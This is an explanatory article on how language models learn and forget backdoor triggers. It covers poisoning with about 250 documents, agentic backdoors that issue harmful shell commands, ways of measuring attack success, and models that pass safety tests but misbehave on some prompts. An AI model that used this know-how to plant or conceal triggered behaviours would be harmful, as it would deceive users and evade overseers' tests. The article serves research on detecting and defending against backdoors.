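# How language models learn, keep and lose rare triggered behaviours: evidence from single training examples

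## Triggered behaviours and how training could produce them

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing how probable each possible next word is, picking one and adding it to the text. Chatbots and coding agents are language models with further training. A *triggered behaviour* is something a model does when a particular cue, the *trigger*, appears in its input, and does rarely or never otherwise. The trigger can be a word, a string of odd characters, a topic, or a system prompt (the standing instructions that a chatbot's operator places before the user's messages).

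*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmless triggered behaviour, in which a model was trained to switch languages. The model continues English text in English until a set phrase of three Latin-looking words appears, and then it continues in German. A user who never types the phrase has no reason to suspect that the model does this.

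Researchers call a triggered behaviour a *backdoor* when someone planted it on purpose, usually through the training data. A *poisoned example* is a training example that contains the trigger and is meant to teach the behaviour. Here, that is a text that switches to German after the phrase. A *clean example* has neither the trigger nor the behaviour. The behaviour need not be visible in the poisoned example. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) produced a model that answered in German to most prompts mentioning the name Michael, although no training example contained a German word. The examples were lists of numbers, and the ones with Michael in the request came from a copy of the model instructed to answer in German.

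### Next-token training

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a model that is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns probability 0.44 to "all" as the next token, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". In training, the text supplies the true next token, and the *loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is 2.53. The loss is zero when the model gives the true token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, describes the loss as how "surprised" the model is.

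Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) report in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* that the average loss of their 16-billion-parameter model fell to roughly 1.7 by the end of pretraining. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 18% for the correct token (e^−1.7).

The parameters are the billions of numbers inside the model that determine its output. The *gradient* of the loss records, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. A *gradient step* moves all of them a short way in the opposite direction. In the notation of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026):

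θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. (Optimisers used in practice also rescale the gradient for each parameter, but the idea is the same.) Computing the loss over all the training data before every step would take far too much computation, so each step uses a *batch*, a small random portion of the data. One full pass through the data is an *epoch*. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved at some step, which researchers can later use to test what the model did at that point.

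A single document has very little weight in training. Liu and colleagues trained on 7.1 trillion tokens in about 420,000 steps, each using a batch of 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 17 million tokens. A 1,000-token document supplies about 1/17,000 of the loss for one step, and a single-epoch run uses it only once.

A handful of such documents could teach a model a triggered behaviour partly because some tokens affect training more than others. The model computes a raw score for each possible token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the model gave the first German word after the phrase a probability of one in 100,000. The loss on that word is 11.5, and the slope is almost −1. A few words later the passage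 is plainly German, so a competent model gives the next German word a probability of 0.9, and the slope is only −0.1. Most of what is new in the example is therefore at the switch to German. Poisoned examples also repeat the same switch, so their small effects can add up. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

A gradient step could reduce the loss where the text switches to German by making German more likely everywhere, or only after the trigger phrase. Only the second change would be a triggered behaviour. The first would raise the loss on ordinary English text elsewhere in the data, so training on that text counteracts it.

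### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, each starting from the checkpoint that the last one left.

*Pretraining* trains a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) uses the same loss on instructions paired with good responses. *Preference training* uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected, and makes the accepted one more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes its own attempts, a program or a judge scores them, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *Post-training* covers everything after pretraining, and *safety fine-tuning* is the part meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave well.

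Real pipelines vary. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, developers often skip preference training when a program can check the model's work. Liu and colleagues ran all the stages and added two between pretraining and SFT, one to improve the model's mathematics, coding and reasoning and one to let it handle longer texts.

| Stage in Liu and colleagues | Data | Batch | Peak learning rate |
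| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 7.1 trillion tokens | 4,096 sequences | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Mid-training | about 100 billion tokens | 1,024 sequences | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Long-context extension | about 214 billion tokens, in two rounds | 128 sequences | 2 × 10⁻⁴, then 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| SFT | about 2.9 million examples, 2 epochs | 128 sequences | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| DPO | 150,000 pairs, 0.75 epoch | 256 pairs | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
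| RL on instruction following | 29,800 prompts, 1,400 steps | 512 responses | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

A checkpoint from every major stage is public, so outsiders can measure what each stage changed. The last column also matters for anything learned early, because the peak learning rate in DPO was 5,000 times smaller than in pretraining and DPO ran for far fewer steps.

*What Broke & Why* notes that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes." By the same reasoning, it cannot directly penalise one either. If the trigger phrase never comes up in post-training, the model never switches to German there, so the switch is never scored. Updates made for other purposes may still damage the switch by accident, because they change the same parameters.

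### Why ordinary tests miss it

A test without the trigger measures the model only when it behaves normally. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with a backdoor that makes a command-line agent issue a harmful command when the trigger appears. Their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. After post-training, the harmful command appeared in 0.0% of outputs on ordinary command-line test prompts.

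Guessing the trigger is also impractical. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, considers a four-token trigger in a model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. There are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible phrases of that length, and trying them all at a million prompts per second would take about 185,000 years. This somewhat overstates the difficulty, because phrases close to the real trigger may also work, and a search can follow gradients or internal activity instead of guessing blindly, although a fixed list of test questions uses neither.

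### Three measurements

Researchers who know the trigger can measure the behaviour directly. Souly and colleagues do this with three numbers, given below for the German switch.

- *Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of outputs that switch to German when the prompt contains the phrase.
- *Clean accuracy* is the share that stay in English when the prompt has no trigger.
- *Near-trigger accuracy* is the share that stay in English when the prompt contains a similar but wrong phrase.

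Suppose someone tests three invented models on 100 prompts of each kind, with one output per prompt.

| Invented model | With the phrase: German | No phrase: English | Wrong phrase: English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 (ASR 90%) | 99 (clean accuracy 99%) | 97 (near-trigger accuracy 97%) |
| B | 90 (ASR 90%) | 99 (clean accuracy 99%) | 40 (near-trigger accuracy 40%) |
| C | 98 (ASR 98%) | 3 (clean accuracy 3%) | 2 (near-trigger accuracy 2%) |

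Model C has the highest ASR but no backdoor, because it writes German with or without the trigger. Model A has learned the phrase. Model B has learned something looser, perhaps "odd Latin-looking words", and only the last column distinguishes it from A. A high ASR alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a specific trigger. For this reason, Clarke and colleagues ask each test question with and without the trigger, and call the versions without it *control prompts*.

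A hundred prompts is also a small sample. A score of 90 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 83% to 94%. A model that makes no slips on 100 clean prompts could still have a true slip rate of up to 3%, which is high for a behaviour that is supposed to be rare.

The names can also be misleading. Khilar's clean accuracy is the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly, about 88% for the models in that study. The model gets most of the other 12% wrong because of its ordinary limits in ability, not because the backdoor activates without its trigger.

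The ASR also depends on what counts as a success. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) studied whether a backdoor passes from one model to another trained on its outputs. The researchers first counted only responses that contained a set refusal sentence word for word. The second models had clearly learned to refuse but worded their refusals differently, so exact matching missed them, and the researchers switched to a judge model. The German switch avoids most of this problem because telling German from English is easy, regardless of how capable the model is. Souly and colleagues chose it partly for that reason and partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They could not have done that with a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because a model that has only been pretrained continues harmful text anyway and has no refusals for the trigger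 to switch off.

### One sample or thirty-two

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, which Jurafsky and Martin compare to rolling a die. So the same triggered prompt can produce German text on one draw and English on the next, and the attack success rate (ASR) depends on how many draws the tester allows.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of responding in German each time we sample a response to a triggered prompt. With one sample per prompt, the ASR is 5%. If we instead take 32 samples per prompt and count the prompt as a success when any of them is in German, the same model's ASR is 81%, because the chance that all 32 are in English is 0.95³², or 19%.

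Hu and colleagues report attack success rate (ASR) both per sample and for the best of 32 samples, computed from the same outputs. For their 4-billion-parameter models after the full pipeline, averaged over three training runs, one trigger had an ASR of 50.9% per sample and 92.7% for the best of 32. A second trigger had 1.8% and 10.5%. The best-of-32 figures should not be compared with per-sample rates from other studies, because they measure different quantities.

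The best-of-32 rate cannot be calculated from the average rate per draw alone. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per draw, the best-of-32 rate would be 1 − 0.982³², or about 44%. The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of prompts. Roughly nine prompts in ten never set off the behaviour in 32 draws, and the rest did so on about 17% of draws. Every prompt contained the trigger, but whether it worked depended heavily on the rest of the prompt.

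Hu and colleagues defend best-of-32 scoring because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and an attacker needs only one success. It also detects weak traces of the behaviour that a single sample would usually miss. The per-sample rate is a better measure of how strongly a model has learned the behaviour, so it is more useful for tracking the behaviour through training. Control prompts need the same number of samples as triggered ones. When Hu and colleagues removed the trigger from their test prompts, they found the harmful command in at most 0.06% of samples, which could become nearly 2% under best-of-32 scoring.

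### Planted and unplanted triggers

A model can learn a triggered behaviour that nobody planted, because it can tie a behaviour to any of the many accidental regularities in its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found fine-tuned models that passed standard safety tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the bad part of their training data. Nobody had set out to teach the models this condition. They also cite Murray and colleagues (2026), who traced unintended behaviours in leading models to uneven formatting and style in the training data.

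Nearly all the evidence on how models learn triggered behaviours comes from planted ones, because they are easier to study. An experimenter who plants a backdoor knows the trigger, how many poisoned examples were used and when the model saw them, and can compute the attack success rate (ASR) at any checkpoint. With an accidental trigger, researchers have none of this information and often don't know that there is anything to look for. But planted triggers are mostly short, fixed and distinctive, while an accidental one may be as vague as a style of formatting. Results on planted triggers are a reasonable starting point for understanding accidental ones, but it is an inference that they carry over.

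Four questions apply to the German switch and to any other triggered behaviour. How does the model learn it, and from how many examples? What makes the model switch only when the phrase appears, instead of writing more German in general? Does later training remove the behaviour or only hide it? What could someone measure, during training or afterwards, to detect the behaviour without already knowing the phrase?

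## How single examples are learned, forgotten and memorized

If a model learns the German switch, it learns it from particular documents at particular steps. To see how, researchers have to follow single examples through training. The method comes from work on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a few classes. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) recorded when the network classified each training picture correctly and when it didn't.

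### Learning events and forgetting events

A *learning event* occurs when the network gets an example right after getting it wrong at the previous check, and a *forgetting event* is the reverse. If six checks on a picture of a truck come out wrong, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, the network has gone through two learning events and one forgetting event. An example is *unforgettable* if the network learns it and never gets it wrong again.

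Checking every picture after every step would have taken too much computation, so Toneva and colleagues checked a picture only when it came up in the current batch. They therefore missed any case where the network forgot a picture and relearned it between two checks, so their counts of forgetting are lower bounds.

They used three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), a version of MNIST with every image's pixels shuffled in the same way, and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They counted an example as unforgettable only if it qualified in all five training runs. Then they removed images from the data, starting with the least forgotten, and retrained the network from scratch.

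| Dataset | Unforgettable examples | Share of the training set | Share they could remove without loss of accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 55,012 | 91.7% | up to 80% |
| Shuffled MNIST | 45,181 | 75.3% | up to 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15,628 | 31.3% | up to 30% |

Removing 35% of CIFAR-10, starting with the unforgettable pictures, lowered accuracy by less than 0.2%, while removing pictures at random lowered it quickly. So the network learned little from the unforgettable pictures that it could not learn from the rest. They were mostly typical, such as a plane against a clear sky, and the forgettable ones were odd or ambiguous.

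How often a picture is forgotten depends mostly on the picture rather than on chance. Counts of forgetting events from different runs had an average correlation of 89%. When the researchers replaced the real updates with shuffled ones, most pictures had less than one forgetting event and none had more than two.

Toneva and colleagues gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 pictures random labels. None of the mislabelled pictures was unforgettable, and they were among the most forgotten. A poisoned example resembles a mislabelled picture because nearly all other English text continues in English, so training on that text works against the switch. Unlike the mislabelled pictures, however, poisoned examples share a trigger. Once a model learns the trigger, it can fit all of them at once, and there is less reason to expect it to forget them. This is an inference, since Toneva and colleagues did not test triggers.

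The method needs changes to work on language models. A pretraining run may use each document only once, leaving no later presentation at which to check whether the model remembers it. Scoring predictions as right or wrong is also too coarse for a model that spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens. Researchers instead test saved checkpoints, measuring either the log probability of a text or whether the model can reproduce it.

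### How one update changes another output

A model forgets an example because it trains on other examples. A short calculation gives the size of the effect.

Let ℓ_q be the log probability that the model gives to some output q, for instance German text after the trigger phrase, and let g_q be the gradient of ℓ_q, which lists how fast ℓ_q rises with each parameter. The loss on a training example i is −ℓ_i, so a gradient step on i with learning rate η adds η g_i to the parameters. For a small step, the change in ℓ_q is the slope in each parameter times the distance that the parameter moved, added up over all parameters:

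Δℓ_q ≈ η (g_q · g_i)

The dot in the formula is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Training on i makes q more likely if the dot product is positive and less likely if it is negative. The approximation's error is proportional to η², so it matters little when steps are small.

Suppose a model has three parameters, the learning rate is 0.1 and the gradient of a poisoned example is (1, 2, 0). These numbers are invented.

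| Output q | Gradient of q | Dot product with (1, 2, 0) | Change in log probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German after the phrase, in a new text | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | +0.3 |
| English in an ordinary text | (−1, 0, 1) | −1 | −0.1 |
| A line of computer code | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 |

The step makes German after the phrase about 1.35 times as likely (e^0.3), even in a text the model has never seen. It also makes ordinary English slightly less likely, because both outputs depend on the first parameter. Now the model trains on the ordinary English text, which is unrelated to the trigger. The dot product of (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1) is −1, so German after the phrase loses 0.1, a third of the 0.3 it had gained. Training on the English text can't undo the whole switch to German, because it doesn't change the second parameter and its gradient shrinks as the model gets better at predicting English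 again.

The rule also helps explain the image results. A typical picture's gradient points in roughly the same direction as those of many other pictures, so training on the others keeps it learned. Toneva and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a network alternately on 5,000 never-forgotten CIFAR-10 pictures and 5,000 forgettable ones. Training on the forgettable pictures only slightly reduced the network's accuracy on the never-forgotten ones, while training on the never-forgotten pictures reduced its accuracy on the forgettable ones much more.

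Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, splits the same rule into three factors:

Δ log p(x_o) ≈ −η A(x_o) K(x_o, x_u) G(x_u, y_u)

Here x_u is the input the model trains on, y_u is its correct answer, and x_o is the input on which we observe the effect. G is the gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct answer. For the correct token this gap is p − 1, the slope that makes the first German word matter much more than the tenth. K measures how much the model's raw scores on the two inputs depend on the same parameters. A converts changes in raw scores into changes in log probability, accounting for the fact that probabilities must add up to 1. An example that surprises the model therefore causes a large update (G), but the update affects only inputs that the model handles with the same parameters (K).

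A classifier gives one answer per picture, while a language model's response is a string of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extended the rule to whole responses. They used it to propose an explanation for one kind of hallucination, in which a fine-tuned model answers question A with phrases or facts from the training response to question B. Training on question B also makes its response more likely for question A, because the model handles the two prompts in similar ways. A triggered behaviour could spread to prompts without the trigger in the same way.

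Applying the full rule to a large model requires a lot of computation. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the rule to estimate how training on one prompt changes a model's response to another, in a study of over-refusal, the tendency of safety-trained models to turn down harmless requests. It considers only the first token of each response, and it approximates the calculation because the exact version would not fit in memory. The first token would be a reasonable choice for the German switch, since it contains most of what is new in the example.

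Over a whole run, the change in an output is the sum of many such steps. The gradients change along the way, but they may change slowly enough for the rule to be useful. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, reports that Ren and Sutherland found the relative influence of one example on others to be roughly stable during fine-tuning. The 2025 study also proves that one-step influence is symmetric, meaning that if training on i raises the log probability of q, then training on q raises that of i by the same amount. This follows from the formula above, because a dot product does not depend on the order. Methods that trace a behaviour back to the training data also rely on one-step influence.

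### What one exposure adds

The rule predicts that the log probability a language model assigns to a text should jump when the model trains on that text, then drift back as the model trains on other data. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured both changes in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*

The researchers had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopaedia-style passages about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, led by a statesman called Zorgon. No model could have been trained on these facts before. The researchers then resumed pretraining from saved checkpoints of the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, an open language model. They used the original data, data order and optimiser state, and changed only some of the batches, to which they added the invented passages. They did this from three points in pretraining,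 after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens.

Forty passages appeared in the training data ten times word for word, once every 100 steps. Another forty appeared ten times on the same schedule, but in a new paraphrase each time. The last forty appeared just once. After the injections ended, training continued on ordinary data for about 1,500 steps.

For each passage, the researchers used 15 test sentences, each ending in a short phrase whose log probability they tracked at every step. Five sentences came word for word from the passage, five were paraphrases, and five had endings that the model could get only by combining several sentences of the passage.

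Chang and colleagues define two quantities. Both start from the peak that the log probability reaches within 50 steps of an exposure. (It takes several steps to peak because the optimiser spreads the effect of each gradient over the steps that follow.) *Effectivity* is the rise from just before the exposure to that peak:

effectivity = ℓ(peak) − ℓ(just before this exposure)

*Retainability* is their name for retention, the share of the total gain that is left t steps after the last peak:

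retainability(t) = [ℓ(t steps after the last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)] / [ℓ(last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)]

Suppose the log probability of "Zorgon's leadership" is −8 before the first exposure, −6 at the last peak and −7 some time later. The model gained 2 and has kept 1, so retention is 50%. At 0%, the log probability would be back at −8. The measure can be misleading when the total gain is close to zero, because it divides by that gain, so the researchers removed such outliers.

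In all three conditions, the log probability jumped after every exposure and began to fall soon afterwards. The jump was largest on the word-for-word sentences, smaller on the paraphrases and smallest on the sentences that required combining facts. The jump was also largest the first time the model saw a passage, and stayed roughly constant after that. The influence rule gives a reason to expect a large first jump, since the model's prediction is furthest from the text then.

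The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure to a passage than the 1-billion-parameter one. But a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one trained on 170 billion, even when Chang and colleagues gave all the checkpoints the same learning rate. They conclude that models trained on more data know more because the data contains more facts and repeats them more often, not because the models get better at learning each one.

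### How long the gain lasts

Chang and colleagues found that retention falls along a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps:

retention(t₂) ≈ retention(t₁) − a log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

The number a is the decay constant. With a = 0.25, the model loses 25 percentage points of its gain between step 10 and step 100 after the peak, another 25 between step 100 and step 1,000, and so on. Forgetting is therefore fast at first and then very slow. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but a straight line against log(t) is logarithmic decay, which eventually reaches zero, while a power law never does.

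The decay constant, a, gives a rough estimate of how long the gain lasts. If retention were 100% one step after the peak, it would reach zero after 10^(1/a) steps, which is 10,000 steps for a = 0.25. The fitted line starts a little higher, and Chang and colleagues report that it reaches zero after 10^11.02 (about 105 billion) tokens, or 25,000 steps at 4.19 million tokens per step. The table gives the same conversion for other conditions, all measured on word-for-word test sentences from checkpoints at about 500 billion tokens.

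| Model and batch size | Passages | Decay constant | Gain gone after (tokens) | Gain gone after (steps) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, 2,048 sequences | identical | 0.25 | 105 billion | 25,000 |
| 7B, 2,048 sequences | paraphrased | 0.21 | 234 billion | 56,000 |
| 7B, 128 sequences | identical | 0.31 | 2.8 billion | 11,000 |
| 7B, 128 sequences | paraphrased | 0.31 | 2.8 billion | 11,000 |
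| 1B, 2,048 sequences | identical | 0.24 | 40 billion | 9,500 |
| 1B, 2,048 sequences | paraphrased | 0.26 | 13 billion | 3,100 |

These lifetimes are extrapolations. The measurements stop about 1,500 steps after the injections, when the first line in the table still has about 31% of the gain left, and nobody checked whether the line stays straight for the next 23,500 steps. The lifetimes are also for passages the model saw ten times, and Chang and colleagues report no fitted line for passages it saw once. Because retention is a share of the gain, the gain from a single exposure would last equally long if its decay constant were the same, but it would be smaller and harder to tell from noise.

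A main finding of the paper is that models forget exact duplicates faster than paraphrases. Ten identical copies raised the log probability more than ten paraphrases did, but the gain also faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two were at a similar level. Chang and colleagues offer this as a reason why removing duplicates from training data improves models. The evidence for faster forgetting is mixed. The difference is clear for the 7-billion-parameter model at its first two checkpoints, but it disappears with the small batch, and the paraphrases faded at least as fast at the smaller model's 500-billion-token checkpoint. Poisoned examples fall somewhere between duplicates and paraphrases anyway, because the trigger repeats exactly and the text around it varies.

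With 128 sequences per batch instead of 2,048, each exposure to a passage produced a larger initial gain, as expected when the passage makes up a 16 times larger share of the batch. But the gain was gone after 2.8 billion tokens instead of 105 billion, 37 times sooner. Most of that difference arises because a small batch uses 16 times fewer tokens per step. Counted in steps, the gain lasted 11,000 instead of 25,000, and at the earliest checkpoint it lasted longer with the small batch (about 33,000 steps) than with the large one (24,000). Tokens are the right unit for asking how often a fact must recur in the data, and by that measure large batches have a clear advantage. It is much less clear that a single small-batch step causes more forgetting than a large-batch step.

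Identical passages faded more slowly at the latest checkpoint (a = 0.20), where the scheduled learning rate was lowest. This difference disappeared when the researchers used the same learning rate at all three checkpoints. Smaller steps on other text undo less of what the model has learned, which is one reason to expect that something learned in pretraining could survive the low learning rates of post-training.

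If a fact recurs at intervals longer than the lifetime of the gain, the model loses what it gained from each exposure before the next and never accumulates enough to state the fact. Chang and colleagues call this limit the *learnability threshold* and suggest that it explains why models are poor at rare facts. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to implant a triggered behaviour. Spread evenly over a run of 420,000 steps, like the pretraining run that Liu and colleagues describe, those documents would appear once every 1,680 steps, well under 25,000 steps. The comparison is very rough because it mixes three different models.

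An invented fact also differs somewhat from a triggered behaviour. In both cases the cue (Zorgon's name, or the trigger phrase) appears almost nowhere else in the data, so little of the other text directly counteracts what the model has learned about it. But after the trigger phrase the model has to overcome a strong prediction of more English, and it has no such prediction about the government of Mars. Chang and colleagues also measured log probabilities without having the models write anything, and a phrase's log probability can rise a lot while the model would still almost never produce it.

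### Memorized text comes and goes

Other researchers have looked at the model's output. To test for verbatim memorization, they usually give the model the beginning of a training text, let it pick the most probable token at every step (*greedy decoding*), and compare the result with the real continuation.

Leybzon and Kervadec (2024), in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo for memorization at 112 checkpoints, 5,000 steps apart. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of about 1.2 million 64-token sequences from its training data, and counted a sequence as memorized if the model reproduced the other 32 tokens exactly. The model passed this test at least once for 44,559 sequences (3.7%). The final model reproduced 26,423 (2.2%), and only 1,127 were memorized at every checkpoint after the untrained one.

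The model memorized and forgot the sequences in between over the course of training. The most common number of unbroken stretches of memorization per sequence was one, but most sequences had between 15 and 20. At the checkpoint three quarters of the way through training, the model reproduced 4,722 sequences that it had failed on at the previous checkpoint. It had reproduced all but 129 of these at some earlier point. At the next checkpoint it failed on 4,538 sequences that it had just reproduced, and it later reproduced all but 102 of those again.

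Leybzon and Kervadec report that memorization is higher early in training and at the very end, and lowest in the middle. The peak at the end is mostly an artefact of how they chose the sequences. If a model reproduced each sequence at a random half of all checkpoints, and we kept only the sequences it reproduced at the final checkpoint, the score would be 100% there by construction and 50% at the checkpoint before. When Leybzon and Kervadec selected on the checkpoint at 75% of training instead, the peak moved there, and they say that nothing was special about the last checkpoint.

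They also found that sequences memorized early usually stay memorized. Of the 3,096 sequences that the model reproduced at its first trained checkpoint, it still reproduced all but 188 at the end of training, and it reproduced nearly half continuously for the last 80% of training. They call these memories "crystallized", and they tentatively advise developers to put sensitive data in the middle of training.

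The sequences memorized by that first checkpoint may have stayed memorized because many were stock text, with near copies throughout the data that the model kept training on. At that checkpoint, the model had completed about 1% of its training. If the sampled documents were spread evenly over the run, it had trained on roughly 11,000 of them and could already reproduce 3,096. Either it had memorized more than a quarter of the sampled documents it had seen, compared with 2% overall, or many of the sequences were stock text it had seen in other documents. The second seems more likely. Only an experiment that places the same text at different points in training could settle this, as Leybzon and Kervadec acknowledge.

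Some of the apparent forgetting and recovery must be due to the test, because greedy decoding can turn a small difference in probability into a completely different text. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.41 and the next most likely token has 0.39, so the model picks the correct one. If an update swaps the two probabilities, the log probability of the correct token falls by only 0.05, but the model now picks the other token, and everything after it may change as well. Leybzon and Kervadec saw sequences where the model got only a word or two wrong, and others where it wrote something entirely different and later went back to the exact original.

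### Latent memories

*Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a text that a model no longer reproduces is still stored in its parameters. The study uses two open models, Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, and only texts that appeared once, early in training. It excludes repetitive texts, which are easy to memorize, and any text that shares a run of 30 or more tokens with another training example.

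They used the *Levenshtein distance* instead of an exact match. This is the smallest number of tokens you must insert, delete or replace to turn the model's continuation into the real one. The continuation was 64 tokens long, so a distance of 5 means the model reproduced nearly all of it, and a distance above 50 means it reproduced almost nothing.

After the first checkpoint, the distances for single texts rose about as often as they fell, with no overall trend. Their spread did not widen over time, which it would have done if each memory were drifting at random. Most texts were never memorized. But some had a distance above 50 at step 10,000 and below 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps, although the model had not trained on them again. Duan and colleagues call these *latent memories*.

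To test whether the text had been in the model all along, Duan and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to every parameter of the checkpoint at step 10,000. They did this 200 times and kept the continuation closest to the original. The noise brought back the latent memories, and the continuations were as close to the originals as those from the later checkpoint. It did not bring back texts that the model had been trained on but never memorized, or texts that came later in training. These two comparisons are important because picking the best of 200 attempts would bring the continuation somewhat closer to the original for any text. They conclude that further training affects a memorized text much as random noise does.

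Without the noise, sampling did not reliably recover the texts, even when the researchers drew 200 continuations at each of four temperatures (settings for how random the choice of tokens is). However, latent memories could be identified by their loss, which was much lower than the loss on texts that the model had not memorized.

A model can easily have low loss on a text and still fail to reproduce it when sampled. If the model gives each of 64 correct tokens a probability of 0.9, its loss is only about 0.1 per token, but the chance of drawing all 64 correctly is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. Even with 200 samples, the chance of getting the full text at least once is only about one in five.

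The models may have seen some of these texts more than once. Duan and colleagues' examples include a stock reply from a chat-room bot and a disclaimer from a blog. Texts like these tend to exist in many slightly different versions, and a filter that looks for 30 identical tokens in a row would miss some of them. Training on a near copy may therefore have helped restore some of the memories that returned "without new exposure". The noise experiment doesn't have this problem, because the model did no training between failing to recall a text and recalling it.

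These results are compatible with the steady decay that Chang and colleagues measured, because average retention can fall while a small minority of texts is retained. Chang and colleagues averaged over all their passages and followed them for roughly the first 1,500 steps, when most of the forgetting happens. Duan and colleagues checked every 3,000 steps and focused on the few texts that remained memorized.

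### Which cue brings a memory back

Most of this work prompts the model with the exact beginning of the text. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Memorization Dynamics in Pythia Models from Instance-Level Insights*, instead shuffled, deleted, inserted or replaced tokens in 32-token prompts taken from 1,000 sequences in the Pythia models' training data. The more they changed the prompt, the less of the original continuation the models produced, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Shuffling had the largest effect. Deleting 16 tokens lowered the memorization score (which runs from 0 to 1) by 0.35 when the prompt had little repetition, but by only 0.01 when it had a lot.

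So a model can learn to link a distinctive text quite closely to its exact cue without anyone intending it. This resembles high near-trigger accuracy, although here the cue is half of the text rather than three words.

The same study reports that larger models show more forgetting, but it measures this across model sizes, not over the course of training. Zhang and colleagues count a text as "newly forgotten" when any smaller model memorized it and the larger one did not. For runs of ten tokens, the rate rises from 0% in the smallest model to 20% in the largest. The smallest model scores 0% by definition, and each larger model is compared with more models, so it has more chances to miss a text that one of them memorized. The result does show that models of different sizes, trained on the same data in the same order, memorize partly different texts. A developer who finds no trace of a text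 in a small model therefore can't assume that the large one is free of it.

Kang et al. (2025), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?*, fine-tuned models on mathematics problems and measured a model's accuracy on each training problem before it had memorized the solution. This accuracy indicated whether the model would still get the problem right after a change in the wording. Earlier checkpoints can therefore be used to distinguish examples the model has only memorized from those it has learned more robustly, even when both look equally well learned at the end of training. Similar measurements for a triggered behaviour might show whether a model first learned a loose cue or the exact phrase, but Kang et al. did not study triggers.

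### When is something forgotten?

A model may still have the German switch even if it continues in English every time a developer tests it at one checkpoint. By the standard of a forgetting event, the model has forgotten the switch, but results on memorized text are a reason not to rely on that conclusion. Nearly all the sequences that OLMo lost at the 75% checkpoint came back, and random noise alone was enough for Pythia to reproduce some texts that had seemed lost.

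A switch to German is easier to detect by sampling than a memorized text is, because it depends mostly on one decision. But if the probability of German after the phrase has fallen to one in 10,000, 32 samples will almost certainly contain no German, even though that probability is still ten times the one in 100,000 that the model might have started from. The log probability of the first German word would show the difference directly.

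That number needs a baseline. Chang and colleagues could use the value from just before the first exposure, because they knew when it happened. Someone who knows the trigger but not the training history could compare the model with one trained without the poisoned examples, or compare the real phrase with a similar but wrong one. It would also help to test several neighbouring checkpoints and to repeat the test with a little noise added to the parameters. None of these studies tried that on a planted trigger, so we don't know whether a lost triggered behaviour comes back as readily as a lost text.

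## How many triggered examples a model needs

Suppose a training set contains 250 documents teaching the German switch, and the developer doubles the amount of clean text. The number of poisoned documents stays the same, but their share of the data halves. The added text protects the model if learning depends on that share, but not if it depends on the number of poisoned documents. In the second case, a bigger training set is more exposed, because it takes in documents from more places while the attacker still needs only 250.

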